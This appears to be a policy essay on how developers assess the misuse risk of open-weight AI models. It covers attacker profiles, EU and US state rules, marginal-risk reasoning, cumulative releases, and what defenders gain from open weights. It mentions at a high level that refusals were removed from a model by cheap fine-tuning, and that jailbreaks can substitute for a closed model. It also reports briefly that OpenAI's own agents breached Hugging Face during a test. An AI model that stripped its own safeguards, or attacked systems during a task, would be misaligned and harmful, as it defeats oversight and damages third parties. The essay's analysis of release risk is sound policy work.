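The scheme also makes some technical choices easier to judge. Meta gave Code World Model ten attempts of 15 minutes at each hacking challenge, or two and a half hours in total if the attempts run one after another. In Zhang's terms this is an attacker in the lowest tier for time, someone who gives up within a day. A week is enough for

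7 × 24 × 4 = 672

such attempts, even on a single copy of the model. The extra attempts would probably add less and less, but nobody can tell from a pass@10 score how much less.

Money has a similar effect. Zhang cites work by AISI in which models solved more cyber tasks when they had a larger token budget, which suggests that evaluations with small budgets have underestimated attackers. The financial tiers rest partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Anthropic spent roughly $4,400 on weakening GLM-5.3's refusals, so plotters with an ordinary budget could afford to do the same if one of them had the skill.

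That proviso shows a weakness in applying the scheme to open weights. Zhang puts people who can alter a model's weights in the fourth of five tiers of technical sophistication, and suggests testing jailbreaks for the lowest tier and fine-tuning for the fourth. But a beginner can download a copy that an expert has already altered. The developer of an open-weight model should therefore probably assume expert retraining, even when considering attackers who can only type prompts.

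The tiers also need firmer definitions, because Zhang's examples don't quite fit them. Zhang puts the graduate researcher in the second tier for technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models, but the researcher has little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The criminal group rents its infrastructure but is in the tier for attackers who own and control theirs. If Zhang places attackers inconsistently, two companies using the same definitions are unlikely to agree on where an attacker belongs.

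Even so, current practice is worse. Of the twelve published frameworks, the one from Magic, a coding company, describes the attacker as a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker for either hacking or weapons.

A shared description would also help readers compare studies that seem to disagree. Zhang mentions a March 2026 study in which novices using leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices using ordinary internet search. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found a far smaller and less certain benefit, but its participants did practical work instead of answering questions.

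Zhang proposes that developers record each profile in a public registry before the results are known, and that an independent body check that the tests match it. This would address METR's complaint that OpenAI had set thresholds for gpt-oss in advance but wouldn't share them. A developer could still choose a conveniently weak attacker, but critics would be able to see the choice and criticize it, as Zach Stein-Perlman did when Meta stated its assumption about Code World Model.

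### What binds developers in Europe

Unlike RAND's requirements and Zhang's profiles, which are only proposals, the EU AI Act is binding. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) describe the Act as the first binding, risk-based attempt to regulate AI anywhere.

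The strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models itself. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

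The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of the ordinary documentation requirements, but not if they pose a systemic risk. Publishing the weights of such a model doesn't exempt its developer from the Act's systemic-risk obligations either.

A common rule of thumb puts training at about six calculations per active parameter for each token of text. For Kimi K3, the threshold would therefore be

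10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

or about 16 trillion tokens. Developers now often train large models on more than that, so Kimi K3 is probably covered. Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters, would need about 52 trillion tokens and is probably not. If so, Meta's assessment of it went beyond what these EU rules demanded.

The Act doesn't specify which tests to run. The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives much more detail. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the early signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

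Several parts of that chapter matter for open weights:

- Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers realistically could. For published weights, this should normally include fine-tuning.
- Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning to a degree that suits the way the company releases the model. No developer has yet shown that it can do this for a capable open-weight model.
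- The duty to protect the weights from theft ends once the company publishes them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose weights are already public.

Signatories must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators. One exception is a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, and the signatory must know of no other difference likely to raise the risk.

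This resembles Meta's argument for Code World Model, but the Code is stricter about the reference model. That model must either predate the Code or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The signatory must also know enough about how it was built and how it behaves. Code World Model scored no higher than Qwen3-Coder on any of Meta's hacking tests, and no higher than gpt-oss-120b on the biology tests. Both of those models came out after the Code, so a signatory would have needed evidence that their developers had assessed them properly, and their being available for download would not have been enough.

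### California and New York

The American state laws mostly require transparency. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. By the same rule of thumb, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold, although later rounds of training also count toward it.

A developer covered by SB 53 must publish a report when it releases a new model. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and its reports must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The law sets no capability level above which a release is illegal.

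SB 53 also contains a version of marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). A developer can therefore use this exclusion if the information is in a textbook, but not if the only source is an open-weight model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and likewise requires large developers to publish a framework. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Neither deadline helps much once weights are published, because the developer may never find out about an incident.

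NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommended in 2024 that the government define which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, and that the results be public where possible. Whether to require such tests is still in dispute. Tech Policy Press' commentary *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that these models should not be exempt from risk requirements. It also argues that the industry's campaign against restrictions on Chinese models blurred the distinction between a ban and risk requirements. The distinction is sound, because having to test a model is much less of a burden than a ban.

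Voluntary promises have had mixed results. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks. Almost two years later, Zhang's list of developers with a published framework did not include Mistral or Z.ai. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had not signed in Seoul.

### The developers' case

Developers have reasonable objections to requiring a full assessment for every open-weight release, starting with cost. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) support more testing but acknowledge that tests involving retraining are particularly hard to run on thousands of models, because fine-tuning takes so much computing power. They call for shared infrastructure to make such tests cheaper. A small laboratory is also unlikely to employ a virologist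 or a professional hacker, let alone pay for a trial like the $1.9 million one in biology.

This objection is much weaker for the largest developers. Suppose the cost of removing refusals grows in proportion to a model's size. Anthropic's experiment on the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 would then cost

$4,400 × 2,800 / 753 ≈ $16,000

on Kimi K3. The real figure could be several times higher, and training the model in biology or hacking would cost more again. But a company that can afford to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters can afford this test.

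The second objection is that rules designed for the largest companies could force smaller developers out. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that open weights let many organisations build and adapt advanced models, which lowers costs and spreads the gains beyond a few companies. Nvidia has an interest in there being many such organisations because it sells the processors they use. The objection still has some force, because a fixed testing cost of a few million dollars would be minor for Meta but could end a university project.

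Many releases are also far from the frontier. A small model that labels personal data doesn't need a cyber range, and a modest coding model may need only a few inexpensive benchmarks to show that it is far below the danger level. Mougán and colleagues argue that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. A sensible reading is that testing should scale with the model's ability, with inexpensive tests for every model and retraining for those that do well on them. Company size is a poor basis for deciding how much to test, since a small team can fine-tune a large public model and release something dangerous.

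A detailed report can be hazardous, which is why OpenAI described its retraining of gpt-oss only in general terms. Zhang accepts that secrecy can reduce this danger but points out that it also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the tests. Developers can avoid much of this problem by giving the sensitive details to a government institute or an outside reviewer and publishing the scores, the assumed attacker and the amount of effort spent. SB 53 similarly lets a company redact its published documents to protect public safety or trade secrets, but the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

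## How the cases differ, and how far comparison with public models can justify a release

Meta, OpenAI and the outside testers of the GLM models made different choices at almost every step.

| | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Code World Model (September 2025) | GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (June and August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Novices and experts with one hour or six | An expert team with several million dollars | Someone who is not an expert in developing language models | Each outside tester chose its own |
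| Elicitation | A chat window for hacking; search, code and papers for planning attacks | Retraining for misuse | Prompts, two basic tools, ten attempts | Light in most tests; Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals |
| Baselines | People with only the internet | o3, plus three open-weight models in biology | Three open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b | Mostly closed models up to seven months older |
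| Outside review | Experts graded the attack plans | Three reviewers of the method; SecureBio also ran tests | SecureBio supplied some tests | Two government institutes, Anthropic, Irregular and others |
| Timing | Before release | Before release | Before release | Mostly after release |
| Decision rule | No significant uplift | Below High, and little added to public models | At or below public models | None published |

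In every case the developer alone decided to publish, and no developer had announced a test score at which it would withhold the model. The cases differ most in their baselines. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta switched from comparing people with and without its model to comparing Code World Model (CWM) with other public models.

The other models in the table would probably have failed the rule Meta applied to CWM, because each outperformed the other open-weight models of its time on at least some tests. Meta's rule can therefore justify releasing a model that trails the best open-weight models, but the developer of the leading open-weight model needs a looser rule or a different argument.

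### The argument from models already public

The argument about marginal risk has three premises:

1. Models at least as useful for an attack are already public.
2. The people who might carry out the attack can already use those models.
3. Someone who can use an equally useful model gains little from having another.

Conclusion: publishing the new model adds little risk.

Comparison with a public model is a convincing argument for releasing a near-copy of it. If someone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to write better French and published the result, it would hardly help hackers. The argument gets weaker the more the models differ in ways that the tests don't measure.

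Equal scores are the usual evidence that public models are equally useful, but scores depend on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI put more effort into gpt-oss than into its rivals, so a rival that still matched it probably was as capable. Meta put equally little effort into CWM and its baselines, which is fair but doesn't show which model would be ahead after retraining. Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months by retraining the same base model, so two models with equal scores could be far apart a few months later.

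Even if two models are equally capable, an attacker may be able to run only one of them. CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved ten of the 40 Cybench challenges. At half a byte per parameter, CWM's weights take up 16 GB and Qwen3-Coder's take up 240 GB. Someone with a single 80 GB processor could therefore run CWM but could not use Qwen3-Coder as a substitute. Meta's argument still holds in this case because gpt-oss-120b, whose weights would need only about 60 GB, would fit on the same processor.

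Running costs can matter as much as size. AISI estimated that a long cyber-range run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A budget of $1,000 would pay for 21 runs with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. Suppose, with invented success rates, that the expensive model completes an attack in 2% of runs and the cheap one in 1%. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is

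1 − 0.98^21 ≈ 35%

for the expensive model and over 99.9% for the cheap one. The cheap model is half as good by the usual measure, yet the attacker would do better with it. (An attacker who has to stay unnoticed could not make 840 attempts, so this applies mainly to work on private copies of the target's software.)

Attackers also differ in which capabilities they could get without the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so well-resourced groups pose most of the risk from them. This would not hold for a small model with the same abilities. Suppose a well-funded group has a 90% chance of obtaining a capability within a year without the release, and a person working alone has a 20% chance. If the release raises both to 95%, the group's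 chance rises by five percentage points and the lone person's by 75. An average over all attackers would hide this difference. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of release decisions, recommends that developers state these probabilities for each type of attacker, with and without the release, and specify what would make them reconsider.

It is also unclear whether closed models belong in the baseline. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. It represented what an attacker could get by jailbreaking a closed model or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. If attackers can do this, a closed model is to some extent already available to them. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the developer can fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights of an equally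 capable model would give attackers permanent access to capabilities they might otherwise lose.

### How small steps add up

Even if every premise is true, it follows only that one release adds little, and a long series of such releases can still add a lot, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their own study of gpt-oss.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 25 on some test of dangerous ability, and society could not tolerate a public model that scores above 50. Developers agree to publish a model only if it beats the best public one by no more than three points. If each release uses the full allowance, the best score after eight releases is

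25 + 3 × 8 = 49

and the ninth release takes it to 52. Each developer could truthfully report that its model added only three points. With a release every two months, the whole process would take a year and a half.

If each release is justified by comparison with models that are already public, risk can grow in small steps. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* compares this to boiling a frog by heating the water slowly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls it a "slippery slope" and rejects comparison with earlier open-weight models as the basis for a release.

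Public models can still become more capable under CWM's rule, even though it looks safer because it allows no lead over them. If the tests were perfect and every developer followed the rule, the best public score could never rise. But tests are noisy, so a model that is somewhat more capable than the public ones may happen to score no higher than they do and be released. Its true ability then becomes part of the next developer's baseline.

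A rule that forbade only statistically significant leads would be much looser. On Cybench, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of 40 challenges. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, a new model could solve 19, a lead of 20 percentage points, and still not be significantly better at the usual 5% level. If each release scored 20 points above the last, the second release in the example above would already pass the limit of 50. A smaller test would allow a larger lead, which would give developers an incentive to use small tests.

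*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, which judge risk against a stable baseline. AI companies have no shared baseline, so they have more freedom to choose one, and they often compare their models with their competitors' latest.

One such chain already exists. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and released it in August 2025. Seven weeks later, Meta used gpt-oss-120b as one of the three baselines in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. Without gpt-oss-120b, CWM would have had the highest score on BioLP-Bench, which tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, so Meta could not have claimed that CWM was at or below its peers on every test.

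This particular link did little damage, since CWM was weaker than gpt-oss-120b in most respects and didn't raise the frontier. But it shows how one company's decision becomes another's evidence. Meta didn't have to ask whether OpenAI had been right to publish gpt-oss. (The EU's Code of Practice closes part of this gap by requiring a risk assessment of newer reference models.)

In the summer of 2026 the steps were much larger than three points. By Z.ai's figures, the best open-weight score on ExploitBench rose from 24% with GLM-5.2 to about 32% with Kimi K3 and then to 54% with GLM-5.3. Neither Moonshot AI nor Z.ai had justified its release by comparison with other open models. But any developer that makes that comparison now can use GLM-5.3 as its baseline, so one company that ignores the rule can loosen it for all the others.

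### Absolute limits, and developers who don't observe them

The usual remedy is an absolute limit, a level of risk that no release may exceed, whatever else is public. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators set a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk. In the example, a limit of 50 rules out the ninth release, even though that release adds only three points. OpenAI's High threshold for biology works similarly because it is based on a novice's gain over a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

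Tse and colleagues want the limit to be lower for open weights than for hosted models because fewer safeguards remain after release. Three contributors to their framework work at Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without publishing a risk threshold. The framework came out in November 2026, so it is too early to tell how Z.ai will apply it.

Setting an absolute limit is difficult because nobody knows which test score corresponds to an intolerable risk. Worse, the limit binds only the developers who accept it. If one company withholds a model that scores 52 and another publishes one that scores 55 two months later, the first company has delayed attackers by two months. That may be enough time to fix some important flaws, but it isn't the lasting protection one might expect from an absolute limit.

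A company that holds back may also loosen its restrictions after a competitor releases a model. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements, under several conditions, if another developer releases a High-capability model without comparable safeguards. Meta declined to publish Muse Spark's weights earlier in 2026 over safety concerns, then promised in August to release a version of the model, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. eWeek links the change to the rapid improvement of Chinese open-weight models. Competition may not be the whole explanation, because Meta also gave the open version more safety training.

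Developers may face this choice soon, though the dates here are rough. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI puts the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, so a comparable one would arrive between June and September. GLM-5.2 came out in June and did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks.

This is only an illustration, because OpenAI applied the High rating as a precaution and GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks than on narrow tasks. Still, a developer that had promised never to publish a High model might have had to decide last summer whether to keep that promise while people could download a similar model. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026. If open models can match the latest jumps in ability with the same lag, they would reach its level between January and April 2027.

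When a model exceeds an absolute limit, comparison with public models can still help estimate how long withholding it would delay access to its capabilities. If several equally capable models are public and just as cheap and easy to run and retrain, withholding another achieves almost nothing. If only one is public and it needs a rack of expensive processors, withholding a smaller version could keep many people from using that capability for months. But someone who argues for publishing above the limit should have to show that the substitutes are equivalent, and a similar score on a 40-question test is not enough.

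### What defenders gain from open weights

So far the calculation has covered only attackers. Supporters of open weights object that this leaves out the benefit to defenders, and they have a point, since none of the Meta or OpenAI assessments in the table estimates that benefit.

The best-known statement of their case is the open letter that Nvidia and other companies signed on 24 July 2026. CBS News counted more than 70 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 by 2 August, with OpenAI among the later ones. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because someone can breach or misuse a closed model too, and outsiders may not be able to detect its faults.

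The attack on Hugging Face in July is a good example. After hosted models blocked its requests, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

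The example has limits because Hugging Face, as an AI company, has the staff and hardware to run a very large model, and most victims of cyberattacks do not. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a broader argument in *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. He wrote that if one person had a superhuman hacking model, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the flaws in their own systems. He expects defenders to have the advantage because their greater computing power lets them get more from the same model.

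This is probably true of governments and large technology companies. It is less clearly true of a small hospital, and an attacker can choose the weakest target. Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models to strengthen critical systems early, so he seems to accept that defenders need help in the near term.

The software developer and blogger antirez argues that open weights are the mildest of AI's risks and that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a leading AI company. The attack on Hugging Face fits this view, since OpenAI's own agents carried it out during a test. But this argument is about which risks matter most, and a larger danger elsewhere doesn't make a particular set of weights safe to publish.

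Anthropic did not sign the letter. In its position statement, also from July, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants the tests to apply worldwide, including in China, which would address the problem of developers ignoring limits that others observe. He thinks China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons, but such an agreement would be hard to reach and enforce.

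The two sides are closer than the public argument suggested, since neither wants a ban and both support testing. They differ over when to impose restrictions. The letter favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants to know about the danger before release. Waiting for evidence of harm may be reasonable with a hosted model, which the developer can still change, but with published weights the evidence would come too late to affect the release that caused the harm.

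They also differ over biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that governments can control physical materials more easily than knowledge. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear, but that would be too late for weights already published. The letter doesn't mention biology. Its argument about defenders works best for software, where the model that finds a flaw can often help write the patch.

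(Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories sell processors, hosting or products built on open weights.)

Developers who count benefits to defenders should measure them from the same baseline as the risks. If a developer argues that attackers gain little from its model because GLM-5.3 is already public, the same reasoning implies that defenders also gain little, since they can download GLM-5.3 too. Hugging Face's experience shows the value of having one capable open-weight model, but it is much weaker evidence for publishing a second.

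An important exception arises because defenders are more selective than attackers about which models they use. When Amodei wrote, US officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which he pointed out would not affect criminals. Under such a ban, an American model as good as GLM-5.2 would give American defenders something they lacked while adding almost nothing for attackers. This is probably the best argument for publishing a model that only matches the competition.

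Developers should also ask whether defenders could get the same benefit without public weights. Hosted access with fewer restrictions, for companies vetted by the provider, would have let Hugging Face analyse its attack log, but it would not have kept the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own machines.

Defenders can benefit more from getting a model before the public than from getting it at the same time as everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare a public release with one that goes to defenders first and leaves attackers a generation behind. Releasing to defenders first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the simulations, depending on the model, and in 95% for Claude Mythos Preview. The benefit came from defenders being ahead, and did not appear when both sides got a better model. These results depend on the game's assumptions, but they count against the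 idea that defenders gain simply because everyone has the same tools.

A head start helps only if defenders use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying the length of the head start to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not install them alone. A fixed-length preview, like the two weeks Z.ai planned for GLM-5.3, would end whether or not anyone had installed the patches.
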